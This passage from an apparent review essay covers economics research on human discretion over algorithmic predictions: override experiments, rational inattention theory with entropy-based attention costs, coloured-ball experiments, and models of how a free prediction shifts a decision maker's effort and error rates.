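A car parts retailer had an algorithm that flagged underperforming products for removal from its shops. The merchants, who chose what the shops stocked, rejected the algorithm's recommendations more than half the time. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested whether the merchants knew better. Shops chosen at random ignored the merchants' overrides, while others followed them. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to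 George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it by more than 23 percent for products that were new to the market. The overall figure was negative because the great majority of car parts are mature or declining products.

New products have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the merchants told the researchers that they regularly talked to the original manufacturers, who see demand for a part long before an independent retailer does. This is because while a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. The merchants had the same contacts for older products, and they overruled the algorithm on those products even though it had years of sales data.

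Merchants at a spare parts chain did better when they could change the algorithm's inputs. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let them adjust the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, and profitability rose by 4.92 percent compared with full automation. Only 521 of the study's 17,476 products were in their growth stage, according to its web appendix, so the sample wasn't weighted towards the products on which the earlier merchants had done well. However, neither experiment directly compared overriding the algorithm with adjusting its inputs, and the tasks were different.

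Hiring managers seem to resemble the bail judges more than the merchants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The firms cared how long workers stayed, because new workers spent a substantial part of their short tenure in paid training. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer. But among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner.

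Managers chose how often to overrule the test, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It also compares averages, so some of the exceptions may still have been excellent. But if managers had made exceptions mainly because they had spotted better candidates, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

### Measuring information through decisions

Most organisations can't run a year-long trial, but many keep records of what people decided and what happened next. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses such records to measure how much an ideal decision maker who already knows the people's decisions would gain from the recorded data. This gain is the value of the information people left unused. The paper also measures what their decisions reveal that the recorded data do not, which is evidence of private information.

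The doctor's records could be analysed in this way even if she never wrote anything down about her patients' routines. If she decides without the prediction, and says yes after a good impression and no after a bad one, her decisions can be used in place of her impressions. An analyst who combined them with the marker would get as many patients right as the doctor does with the prediction. Guo and colleagues extend the calculation to single cases to find which predictions a person could use better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies similar reasoning to explanations of an algorithm's output. In its analysis, the explanations alone added little to the information in people's decisions, but the decisions did add information to the explanations.

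However, a yes-or-no decision can hide most of what a person knows. When missing a responder counts three times as much as treating a patient in vain, the doctor with the prediction treats all 600 patients with a favourable marker, whatever her impression. Her decisions therefore don't reflect what she learned in the conversation, although she could still tell the likely responders from the unlikely ones. An analyst would have to ask her for a probability or read her notes to detect that knowledge.

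### When the algorithm gets more data

Whether a person's information is private depends on what an algorithm can read, and that has changed a great deal since Meehl wrote. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, so facts that were once only in a doctor's handwritten notes can become inputs. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to search text for signals that decision makers have not used. Some of what experts now contribute is recorded somewhere but absent from the algorithm's inputs, and they are likely to lose that advantage.

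People can also choose what to find out. An algorithm typically assesses everyone on the same set of facts, while a doctor can ask one patient about night shifts and another about a recent bereavement. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) concludes that the larger number of facts an algorithm can take in is generally worth more than this flexibility, unless the person choosing between the two kinds of evaluation knows precisely how the facts are related. Professor Glotz knows exactly which fact the table is missing, but someone who merely feels that her case is special would, on this argument, usually do better with the algorithm that considers more facts about her.

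More data won't help with facts that nobody has recorded, and often a person has to collect them. Meehl accepted that a clinician might be needed to observe a patient's behaviour or facial expression and record it for the formula. The car parts merchants could similarly enter what they hear from suppliers. The algorithm would then have the information, but someone would have to keep talking to the suppliers unless they agreed to share their sales figures directly.

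## Limited attention as a cost of information

So far the doctor's conversation has had a fixed length and reliability, but a real doctor decides what to ask about and when to stop. Rational inattention is a theory of how people would make these choices if they weighed better decisions against the attention those decisions require. The economist Christopher Sims set it out in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) works out what the theory implies for choices among a few options, such as which job candidate to hire after interviews.

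### Entropy and the attention cost

The theory needs a measure of uncertainty, and it uses entropy. If a person believes with probability $\mu$ that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the entropy of her belief is

$$H(\mu)=-\mu\ln\mu-(1-\mu)\ln(1-\mu)$$

Entropy is zero when she is certain and highest, at 0.693, when she thinks yes and no are equally likely. It is 0.673 at a belief of 60 percent, 0.500 at 80 percent and 0.325 at 90 percent. Moving from 90 percent to certainty therefore removes 0.325 units of uncertainty, compared with 0.02 for moving from 50 to 60 percent.

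The attention cost, λ, is what the person pays to remove one unit. She can't know in advance what she will find, and some findings leave her less certain than before, so the theory charges her for the expected fall:

$$\text{cost}=\lambda\,\big(H(\mu)-\mathbb{E}[H(\text{updated belief})]\big)$$

λ has the same units as the payoff. If a right decision is worth 1 and λ is 0.5, removing one unit of uncertainty costs her as much as half a right decision. Time pressure and multitasking raise λ.

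Matějka and McKay explain why the cost of information might depend on entropy rather than, say, minutes with the example of a person who pays a fixed price for every yes-or-no question she asks. The number of questions she should expect to need, and so her expected cost, is proportional to the expected fall in entropy. Learning the result of a coin toss takes one question and reduces entropy by 0.693 units.

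### Choosing a signal means choosing error rates

The person can choose any signal. She can learn one thing in detail and ignore another, and she can be careless where mistakes matter least. The only restriction is Bayes' rule, which requires that her possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, average out to her prior.

The doctor could still investigate in an enormous number of ways, but most are wasteful. If two findings would both lead her to say yes, the attention she uses to tell them apart doesn't change her decision. In a yes-or-no decision she therefore needs at most two findings, one for each answer. She then only has to choose how often to say yes when the drug works and how often to say yes when it doesn't. These two rates determine her error rates, and Matějka and McKay prove that she can choose them directly, without thinking about signals.

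For the 600 patients with a favourable marker, the doctor starts with a 60 percent belief that each will respond to treatment. Her short conversation gives 480 right decisions, with 48 false positives and 72 false negatives, and removes an average of 0.186 units of uncertainty per patient. She could get 480 right with less attention by leaning towards treatment, since most of these patients will respond. The approach that takes the least attention is to treat 400 patients, with 80 false positives and 40 false negatives, which removes only 0.173 units per patient.

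### The investigation limits

How much should she find out? Suppose a right answer pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. If she says yes at an updated belief $g$, she is right with probability $g$, and if she says no she is right with probability $1-g$. Subtracting the attention cost, her expected result is the average, over her two findings, of

$$g+\lambda H(g)\ \text{ after a yes},\qquad (1-g)+\lambda H(g)\ \text{ after a no},$$

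minus $\lambda H(\mu)$, which depends on her prior and is out of her hands. The expression for a yes is highest where its slope is zero:

$$1-\lambda\ln\frac{g}{1-g}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g=\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}$$

The expression for a no is the mirror image of the one for a yes and reaches the same height at $g=1/(e^{1/\lambda}+1)$. The best she can do is end up at one of these two peaks every time. She can do this whenever her prior lies between them, because some mix of the two beliefs then averages to the prior. These two beliefs are the investigation limits, which Boyacı and colleagues also obtain from Matějka and McKay's general solution. The limits are 0.269 and 0.731 for λ = 1, and 0.119 and 0.881 for λ = 0.5.

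A person who starts anywhere between the limits stops at one of those limits, so her accuracy equals the upper limit whatever her prior was. With λ = 0.5, a doctor who starts at 60 percent and one who starts at 20 percent are both right 88.1 percent of the time, but the first has to remove more than twice as much uncertainty to reach that accuracy. Per 1,000 patients, the first doctor makes 75 false positives and 44 false negatives, and the second makes 13 false positives and 107 false negatives.

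A person whose belief is outside the limits decides without investigating. Suppose λ = 1 and her belief is already 80 percent. An investigation that would either raise her belief to 90 percent or lower it to 30 percent would improve her accuracy from 80 to 86.7 percent, a gain of 0.067, but it would remove 0.128 units of uncertainty and so cost 0.128. No other investigation is worthwhile either, because the expression for a yes falls more and more steeply past its peak. Splitting her belief into a higher one and a lower one therefore loses more on the high side than it can gain on the low side. With λ = 0.5, 80 percent is within the limits, and the same investigation is worthwhile because it costs 0.064, slightly less than its gain.

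For a fixed belief μ, a decision maker stops investigating once her cost of attention λ exceeds $1/|\ln(\mu/(1-\mu))|$, which is about 2.5 for a belief of 60 percent. A doctor with a full waiting room and a λ above this threshold behaves optimally if she says yes to all 600 patients without talking to them. At a belief of exactly 50 percent there is no threshold, and she should always look into the case at least a little.

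These results assume that the two errors are equally bad. Suppose instead that missing a responder counts as a loss of 3, while treating someone in vain still counts as a loss of 1. For λ = 1 the limits become 3 and 64 percent, and accuracy now varies with the prior. The short conversation could not change the doctor's decision. If she can choose her questions, she should still investigate when the prior is 60 percent, but she should look for something rare and nearly conclusive, such as a job that makes fixed hours impossible. She would then refuse the drug to only about 43 of the 600 patients, of whom one or two would have responded.

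### Experiments with coloured balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory on students in New York. The students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count carefully could get every answer right, but very few did.

In one experiment, 28 students chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a risky one that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. (Points were chances of winning a cash prize.) There was little to gain from looking closely, and when there were 51 red balls, the students took the risky option only 28 percent of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made it worth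 finding out how many red balls there were, and students who found 51 took the original risky option. When there were 51, the students now chose that option 56 percent of the time. If people's perception were fixed, a new option could only draw choices away from the existing ones. Matějka and McKay had shown that rationally inattentive people could instead choose an existing option more often after a new one was added.

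In another experiment, 52 students judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, 50 times at each of four reward levels. A right answer earned a 5, 40, 70 or 95 percent chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose with the reward, from 67 to 75 percent. For 81 percent of the students, Dean and Neligh found no significant conflict with the idea that they were weighing the reward against some cost of attention.

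The entropy cost does much worse. In the theory, multiplying the reward by 19 has the same effect as dividing λ by 19. With λ inferred from 67 percent accuracy at the lowest reward, a person should make about one mistake in several hundred thousand rounds at the highest. The students made a mistake in one round out of four. Individual students also responded to rewards less than the formula predicts, which matters because pooling people with different attention costs can make a group look unresponsive even if each member follows the formula. Of 221 comparisons of one student's accuracy at two rewards, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than predicted and only 8 a stronger one.

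A third experiment comes close to testing the investigation limits. The 54 students in it were told beforehand that one answer had a 50, 60, 75 or 85 percent chance of being right. A student's accuracy at even odds indicates her upper limit. In theory, once the stated chance exceeds that limit, she should stop looking and always give the likelier answer. Between 27 and 35 percent of the students who should have stopped did, depending on the stated chance, compared with 0 to 13 percent of those who should have kept looking. The limits therefore help to predict who will stop, but most of the students who should have stopped still looked at least now and then. Some of these looks may have been sensible, since a screen on which the colours happen to be clustered takes little effort to read.

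### Is attention for sale?

In Sims's 2003 version, a person has a fixed capacity for attention, measured in entropy, and decides only how to use it. Matějka and McKay note that for any single decision both versions predict the same pattern of choices, because the Lagrange multiplier on the capacity limit takes the place of λ. The versions differ when the stakes change, because a person with a fixed capacity is already as accurate as she can be for a small reward, and a larger one can't make her more accurate.

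*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test of any theory in which the set of things a person can learn doesn't depend on the reward, whether or not that set involves entropy. In simple guessing tasks like the one with the balls, such theories require accuracy to be the same at every reward. The students who judged 49 against 51 red balls clearly fail this test. So do the participants in an experiment from *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018), who had to say whether a display of 24 polygons contained more seven-sided or more nine-sided ones.

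In an experiment by Dewan and Neligh, the same 81 people did two tasks. When they had to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, their accuracy was almost 24 percentage points higher for the top quarter of rewards than for the bottom quarter. When they had to say whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, the reward made almost no difference. People can recount dots, but looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much. From this, *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* concludes that a fixed capacity may suit tasks in which extra effort is useless.

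People can also fail to respond to higher rewards because they already do well at low ones. When students judged how many of seven equations were correct, they were right more than 80 percent of the time at the lowest reward, and the small improvement at the highest reward could have been due to chance.

The doctor's conversation with the patient is probably more like counting dots, because she can learn another fact by asking another question about his working hours. Judging whether he is telling the truth may be more like judging an angle.

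### States that look alike

The entropy cost depends only on probabilities, not on how similar two situations look, so it makes telling 50 red balls from 51 no harder than telling 50 from 60. Under this formula, a patient whose routine is barely workable would be as easy for the doctor to classify as one who works a different shift every week.

Dean and Neligh tested the entropy cost with 23 students, who won $10 for correctly saying whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50. Because the prize was the same at every distance from the threshold, the entropy cost implies that accuracy should be the same too. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each extra ball of distance. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) reports that the entropy cost has predicted a number of results correctly, but gives its failure to reflect how similar the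 states are as a reason to look for other cost functions.

The economists Hébert and Woodford propose one remedy. They group neighbouring states, such as 50 and 51 red balls, and add an information cost for telling apart the members of a group. This makes similar states harder to distinguish, but it changes nothing when only two states are possible, so it can't explain why people respond so weakly to rewards.

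### Other ways to price attention

To explain the weak response, Dean and Neligh tried two changes to the cost function. The first raises the fall in entropy to a power, so that each further unit of certainty costs more than the last. For the data on rewards alone, the best-fitting power was 4.2, so removing twice as much uncertainty costs almost 19 times as much. The second replaces entropy with generalised entropy, a more flexible measure of uncertainty. They fitted each model to the experiments on rewards and on likeness together. The scores below penalise both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better.

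| Cost of attention | Allows a weak response to rewards | Allows close calls to be harder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | No | No | 1,689 |
| Entropy with neighbouring states | No | Yes | 1,690 |
| The same, raised to a power | Yes | Yes | 670 |
| Generalised entropy with neighbouring states | Yes | Yes | 647 |

In the published version, Dean and Neligh (2023) again conclude that a cost with both kinds of flexibility fits best.

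Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start instead from the intuition that doing the same test twice should cost twice as much. The entropy cost doesn't have this property. If a doctor starts at even odds and a test is right 80 percent of the time, the first test removes 0.193 units of uncertainty. A second, independent test of the same kind removes only 0.126 on average, so it would cost about a third less for the same work. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz propose a cost function with constant marginal costs. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) generalises the entropy cost so that attention can respond differently to incentives.

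Attention costs can also be estimated without assuming a formula for them. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) examines how far they can be recovered from choices alone. If we treat Dean and Neligh's students as one person, that person gave up 8 percentage points of extra accuracy when a right answer was worth 5 points, but not when it was worth 95. The extra accuracy must therefore have cost between 0.4 and 7.6 points. Testing more rewards in between would narrow the range. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues compare this to working out a competitive firm's production costs from how much it supplies at each price.

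The earlier result that the investigation limits don't depend on the prior holds for any cost proportional to the expected fall in a fixed measure of uncertainty, though the limits themselves differ between measures. If the fall is raised to a power, the limits do depend on the prior. In the experiment that varied the stated chances, this power model best described 43 percent of the students, more than any other model did. The claim that people reach the same accuracy whatever their prior is therefore less secure than the claim that they look harder when more is at stake.

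### Rules of thumb

People do not literally calculate the logarithms in rational inattention models when they look at coloured balls. An older view, from the economist Herbert Simon, is that people "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find something good enough. Dean and Neligh acknowledge that experiments support this view when people choose among many options that are each easy to understand, but argue that it explains little about a choice between two options that are hard to understand, where there is nothing to search through. Satisficing can also be the optimal strategy for certain attention costs, which would make it a special case of rational inattention.

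A theory that allows any cost function is consistent with most rules of thumb. In the experiment on rewards, students fit the theory as long as they didn't become less accurate as the reward rose and didn't answer against their own evidence. A student who followed the rule "count half the screen if the prize is big, otherwise guess" would meet both conditions without having worked out how much counting was worthwhile. The experiments are good evidence that people attend more when the reward for it is larger, but much weaker evidence that they choose the best amount of attention.

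Some students in the same experiment gave the task hardly any attention, whatever the reward. For 29 percent of students, the best-fitting model was one in which they learned nothing from the screen. Dean and Neligh added this model to their list because a number of students rushed through the rounds and gave nearly the same answer every time. These students may have had a very high attention cost, or they may have decided at the start not to bother. Their choices would look almost the same either way.

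## How a free but partial prediction changes effort and errors

A person who decides how much attention to give a case responds to a prediction by revising her belief and reconsidering how much more she wants to find out. Boyacı and colleagues model both responses. In their model, a rationally inattentive person learns one of two signals from an algorithm without any effort. They compare her accuracy, errors and effort with what they would have been without the algorithm.

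### The model

The right answer is yes only if two signs are favourable, as with the doctor's marker and routine. Without the algorithm, the doctor starts with a belief µ that the drug will work and can investigate anything, including the marker, at the attention cost λ. With the algorithm, she first learns the marker for free. If it is unfavourable, her belief drops to zero and she stops there. If it is favourable, her belief rises to µ⁺ and she decides whether to investigate further. Because her updated beliefs must average to µ, the marker is favourable for a share µ/µ⁺ of patients.

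A right answer counts as 1, and both errors are equally bad. Let $g$ be the upper investigation limit, at which she stops and says yes. The lower limit is then $1-g$. If she starts between the limits, every investigation ends at one of them, so the share of patients to whom she says yes, $p$, has to satisfy

$$p\,g+(1-p)(1-g)=\mu\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{\mu-(1-g)}{2g-1}$$

Each of her answers is wrong with probability $1-g$, so her false positive rate is $(1-g)\,p$ and her false negative rate is $(1-g)(1-p)$. Effort reduces her utility by $\lambda\,(H(\mu)-H(g))$ per patient. If her starting belief is outside the limits, she makes no effort and gives the likelier answer.

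With the prediction, the same formulas apply with µ⁺ in place of µ. The results are then multiplied by µ/µ⁺, because only patients with a favourable marker still require effort or lead to errors.

### A prediction that makes attention worthwhile

In the earlier example with two equally likely signs, 500 of 1,000 patients have a favourable marker and 250 have both signs, so µ is 25 percent and µ⁺ is 50 percent. With λ = 1, the investigation limits are 26.9 and 73.1 percent.

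Without the algorithm, the doctor starts just below the lower limit. Investigating isn't worth the effort, so she refuses everyone the drug. She is right about 750 patients and misses all 250 who would have responded.

With the algorithm, she refuses the 500 patients with an unfavourable marker and is right every time. For the other 500, the odds are now even, so investigating is worth the effort. She investigates each until she is 73.1 percent sure of either answer, which gives her about 366 right answers and 67 errors of each kind. Her overall accuracy is 86.6 percent, and her expected effort rises from zero to 0.055 per patient. The algorithm alone would have been right about 750 patients, so the two do better together than either would alone.

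### A prediction that replaces attention

Now suppose the drug works for 500 of 1,000 patients, and 625 of the 1,000 have a favourable marker. Then µ is 50 percent and µ⁺ is 80 percent. Without the algorithm, the doctor starts at even odds and investigates everyone. She is right 73.1 percent of the time, and her effort averages 0.111 per patient.

With the algorithm, she refuses 375 patients outright. She is 80 percent sure about the other 625, which is above the upper limit, so she treats them all without asking any more questions. She gets 875 patients right, many more than before, but the algorithm alone would have got the same 875 right.

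| λ = 1 | 25% → 50%, alone | 25% → 50%, with prediction | 50% → 80%, alone | 50% → 80%, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 86.6% | 73.1% | 87.5% |
| False positives | 0% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| False negatives | 25.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Effort cost | 0 | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0 |

The second prediction leads to slightly higher accuracy and the doctor spends no effort, so it is better on both measures. But if a hospital keeps a doctor in charge because she might catch the algorithm's mistakes, in the second case it is paying for checks she no longer makes.

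### What can get worse and what cannot

Boyacı and colleagues prove what happens for every combination of the doctor's beliefs before the prediction and after a favourable one. The result depends on where these two beliefs fall relative to the investigation limits.

| Belief before | Belief after a favourable sign | Effort | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the limits | Below | None either way | None either way | Unchanged |
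| Below | Between | Rises from zero | Rise from zero | Fall |
| Below | Above | None either way | Rise from zero | Fall to zero |
| Between | Between | Rises or falls | Rise | Fall |
| Between | Above | Falls to zero | Rise or fall | Fall to zero |
| Above | Above | None either way | Fall | None either way |

Accuracy does not fall in any row. If the doctor's accuracy is plotted against her starting belief, the curve begins at 100 percent when she is sure the answer is no, falls to $g$ at the lower limit, stays flat until the upper limit, and rises back to 100 percent when she is sure the answer is yes. The prediction replaces her starting belief with one of two beliefs that average out to it. Because the curve never bulges upwards, her average accuracy at those two beliefs is at least as high as at the original one. In the first worked case, accuracy stays at 100 percent for the 500 patients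 with an unfavourable marker, whom the doctor refuses with or without the prediction, and rises from 50 to 73.1 percent for the other 500.

False negatives can't rise, because every patient the drug would help has a favourable marker. The algorithm therefore never leads the doctor to refuse one of these patients outright. She also starts out more optimistic about them than she would without the algorithm, so she is less likely to refuse them by mistake.

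False positives rise even though the algorithm makes no mistakes and the doctor is as careful as her time allows. Suppose her belief is between the limits both before and after a favourable sign. She still says yes at the same level of confidence, so the same share of her yeses is wrong, but she says yes to more people. With the algorithm, many of the patients she refuses have no chance of responding, whereas without it every patient she refuses has some chance. Her beliefs must still average µ, so more of them must end at the upper limit.

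When a favourable sign lifts her over the upper limit, false positives rise only if her prior was below

$$\left(e^{2/\lambda}+e^{1/\lambda}-\frac{e^{2/\lambda}-1}{\mu^{+}}\right)^{-1}$$

For λ = 1 and µ⁺ = 80 percent, this is about 47 percent. The prior in the second worked case was 50 percent, so false positives fell a little. With a prior of 40 percent, they would have risen from 7.6 to 10 percent, even as accuracy rose from 73.1 to 90 percent.

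The table also shows that the doctor improves on the algorithm only if µ⁺ lies between her limits, because otherwise she doesn't investigate after a favourable sign. A hospital can't tell whether she will improve on it from the algorithm's accuracy alone, because that also depends on λ. She could improve on an algorithm on a quiet morning and simply follow the same algorithm in the evening.

### Why an overloaded person can end up working harder

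Boyacı and colleagues find that people can put in more effort when an algorithm does part of the job for them. This happens when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

In the first worked case, the prediction settles half of the cases, which saves whatever effort the doctor would have spent on them. It also turns the other half into toss-ups, which are the hardest cases to resolve. If she would investigate both with and without the prediction, her effort rises when

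$$\frac{\mu}{\mu^{+}}\big(H(\mu^{+})-H(g)\big)>H(\mu)-H(g)$$

Here µ/µ⁺ is one half, $H(\mu)$ is 0.562 and $H(\mu^{+})$ is 0.693, so the condition becomes $H(g)>0.4315$. This holds when her upper limit is below 84.5 percent, which requires λ to be above about 0.59.

| λ | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with prediction | Effort cost alone | Effort cost with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.124 | 0.081 |
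| 0.5 | 88.1% | 94.0% | 0.099 | 0.082 |
| 0.75 | 79.1% | 89.6% | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 86.6% | 0 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 81.1% | 0 | 0.030 |

A doctor with plenty of time (λ = 0.3) would investigate all 1,000 patients without the prediction, but only half of them with it. An overloaded doctor (λ above 0.91) would investigate no one without the prediction. With it, a little effort becomes worthwhile for 500 patients. She then works harder than she would without the algorithm, but still less than a doctor with more time.

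She chooses to make the extra effort and isn't worse off for it. Boyacı and colleagues prove that the prediction never lowers her accuracy minus a penalty for effort. With λ = 1, this difference rises from 0.75 to 0.81. But a manager who bought the algorithm to relieve exhausted staff might be surprised to see them work harder.

If µ⁺ is at least 50 percent and µ is above 1 − µ⁺, as in the second worked case, the prediction can only lower effort, because fewer cases are left to investigate and each is less uncertain than before. In the report's main example, where µ is 36 percent and µ⁺ is 60 percent, the prediction raises effort only when λ is between about 1.3 and 2.5. Below that range, the effort saved on settled cases exceeds the effort added on the rest. Above it, the doctor is so short of attention that she says yes at 60 percent without investigating.

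### Errors that cost different amounts

The results so far assume that a needless treatment is as bad as a missed responder. In an extension, Boyacı and colleagues let the value of a correct no differ from the value of a correct yes. The prediction still never increases false negatives, but it can still increase false positives and effort. Making a false positive worse widens the range of beliefs in which the prediction leads to more false positives. This is because a doctor who especially wants to avoid needless treatment treats very few patients when she works alone, so a favourable marker can turn more of her decisions from no to yes.

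The claim about accuracy needs rewording, because a prediction can improve decisions while making fewer of them correct. Suppose missing a responder is a loss of 10 units and treating someone in vain is a loss of 1, so treatment is the better choice when its chance of success is above 9 percent. The drug works for 5 percent of patients, and for 20 percent of those with a favourable marker. The doctor is too busy to investigate anyone. Without the algorithm, she treats nobody and is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. With it, she treats the 250 who have a favourable marker, 200 of them in vain, and is right about 800. Her accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, but her total loss also falls, from 500 units to 200.

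A free prediction can't lower the average payoff from the final decision. Chen and colleagues prove this for every problem with two possible truths, whatever the payoffs and number of options. Boyacı and colleagues' theorem is a special case. Chen and colleagues' proof covers any attention cost proportional to the expected fall in a fixed measure of uncertainty, so it doesn't depend on entropy, which fitted the experiments with coloured balls poorly. It would cover the generalised entropy that fitted those experiments best, but not the second-best fit, which raises the fall in entropy to a power.

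### An algorithm that makes mistakes

The algorithm in the basic model reads the marker perfectly. If it sometimes misreads it, an unfavourable prediction is no longer conclusive, and the doctor may want to investigate after either prediction.

Suppose that the drug works for half of all patients and the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the drug works for the patient. With λ = 0.5, the doctor's limits are 11.9 and 88.1 percent. Alone, she is right 88.1 percent of the time with an effort of 0.164. The prediction moves her belief to 80 or 20 percent. Both are between the limits, so she keeps investigating until she reaches one of them. She is still right 88.1 percent of the time and makes as many errors of each kind as before, but her effort drops to 0.068. Boyacı and colleagues show that this happens whenever her prior and both of her possible updated beliefs lie between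 the limits. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would show no benefit from the algorithm, even though it cut her effort by more than half.

Unlike a perfect prediction, an imperfect one can also raise false negatives. This happens to people who start out strongly inclined to say yes. With λ = 1 and a prior of 75 percent, the doctor treats everyone without investigating, so she misses nobody and is right 75 percent of the time. An algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time gives her an unfavourable prediction for 350 of 1,000 patients. Her belief about them drops to 43 percent, and she starts to investigate. False positives fall from 25 to 8.3 percent, false negatives rise from zero to 6.2 percent, and accuracy reaches 85.6 percent, which is better than the algorithm's 80. Here an unfavourable prediction raises her effort from zero, whereas only a favourable one could do so when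 the algorithm read the marker perfectly.

The same three economists, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, later added explanations to the model in *Beyond the Black Box*. In this version, the algorithm is completely reliable on some cases and no better than a coin toss on the rest. The person doesn't know which kind of case she has, but an explanation gives her a hint. An algorithm that is reliable for 60 percent of patients and guesses for the other 40 is right 80 percent of the time, so it fits the example with λ = 0.5.

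By the paper's formulas, explanations raise the doctor's accuracy above 88.1 percent only if they are right more than about 68 percent of the time. Up to that point, all her possible beliefs stay between the limits, and she ends up equally sure whatever the explanation was. With perfect explanations, she would be right 95.2 percent of the time.

Better explanations also change which mistakes she makes. The share of cases in which she follows a wrong prediction falls from 10.7 to 2.4 percent, but the share in which she rejects a correct one rises from 1.3 to 2.4 percent. The second share rises because, once she knows that the prediction for a patient is only a guess, she relies on her own investigation and sometimes overrules a correct guess. *Beyond the Black Box* proves that in its model better explanations never increase the first kind of mistake and never reduce the second. Explaining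 more therefore cannot reduce both, although it does reduce the total in this example.

Effort can fall and then rise as explanations improve. In this example, it falls from 0.068 to 0.056 as the explanations become good enough to matter, then rises to 0.066 when they are perfect. With perfect explanations, the doctor does no work when the prediction is reliable, but she has to judge the case without its help when it isn't.

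### Too little trust and too much

People don't always trust an accurate algorithm. Boyacı and colleagues model mistrust by letting the person move only part of the way from her prior to the belief the prediction would justify. They prove that the prediction raises her expected accuracy or leaves it unchanged at every level of trust above zero.

The calculation uses the person's own beliefs. If the algorithm is unreliable and she knows how unreliable, the calculation is correct. If she wrongly doubts an algorithm that is always right, the calculation gives the accuracy she would expect, not the accuracy she gets.

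Suppose the doctor in the first worked case moves her belief only halfway to where full trust in the marker would put it. An unfavourable marker lowers her belief from 25 to 12.5 percent, and a favourable one raises it to 37.5 percent. She expects to be right 80.3 percent of the time but is right 83.7 percent of the time, because every unfavourable marker is conclusive even though she doesn't think so. That is better than the 75 percent she achieves alone but short of the 86.6 percent she would reach with full trust. Her mistrust mostly adds false negatives, which are 13.8 percent instead of 6.7 percent.

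Too much trust is more dangerous, and it can't arise in the basic model, where the algorithm can be trusted completely. Suppose the odds are even, λ is 1 and the algorithm is right 70 percent of the time. A doctor who knows this keeps investigating and is right 73.1 percent of the time. One who thinks the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time stops investigating and follows it, so she is right 70 percent of the time. Overestimating the algorithm's accuracy by ten percentage points has made her less accurate than she was without the free prediction.

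*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who make this kind of mistake and examines when a better AI still improves the joint result. Experience may not correct these mistakes. The paper reports that de Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) show that a person who supervises a machine may never find out whether it is better than she is, partly because she doesn't explore enough. For instance, a doctor who treats every patient the algorithm recommends treating sees how those patients fare, but not what she would have noticed by asking.

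The model also assumes that the person knows how her own findings relate to the prediction. Amin and colleagues drop this assumption.

### Tests that come in whole units

In the theory, a person can stop at exactly the level of certainty she wants, but real investigations often come in fixed units, such as a scan or a second appointment. Boyacı and colleagues examine what happens if she can only repeat a standard test that is right 70 percent of the time and lowers her payoff by 0.1 with each use.

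At even odds one test is worth its price, because it raises her accuracy from 50 to 70 percent. Now an algorithm gives her a free sign that is never wrong. An unfavourable sign, which she sees one time in six, settles the case. A favourable one raises her belief to 60 percent. The test would now improve her accuracy by 10 percentage points, which is exactly what it costs, and Boyacı and colleagues assume that she skips it. Her overall accuracy is then

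$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.6+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 1\approx 0.667$$

Her accuracy was 70 percent without the algorithm. The example doesn't depend on the tie. If a favourable sign raised her belief to 62 percent, she would clearly prefer to skip the test, and her accuracy would be 69.4 percent. But accuracy falls only in a narrow range, because once the favourable sign raises her belief above 62.5 percent, the prediction is informative enough to make up for the lost test.

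Boyacı and colleagues use the example to defend their own approach. They consider a model not credible if free and perfectly accurate information can make decisions less accurate, so they prefer one in which this can't happen. The argument isn't very convincing, because the person in the example behaves sensibly. She gives up a little accuracy to save the price of a test, and is better off overall. Experiments are needed to test whether people do this.

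### More than two possible truths

With three possible truths, such losses can occur even if the person can investigate in any way she likes.

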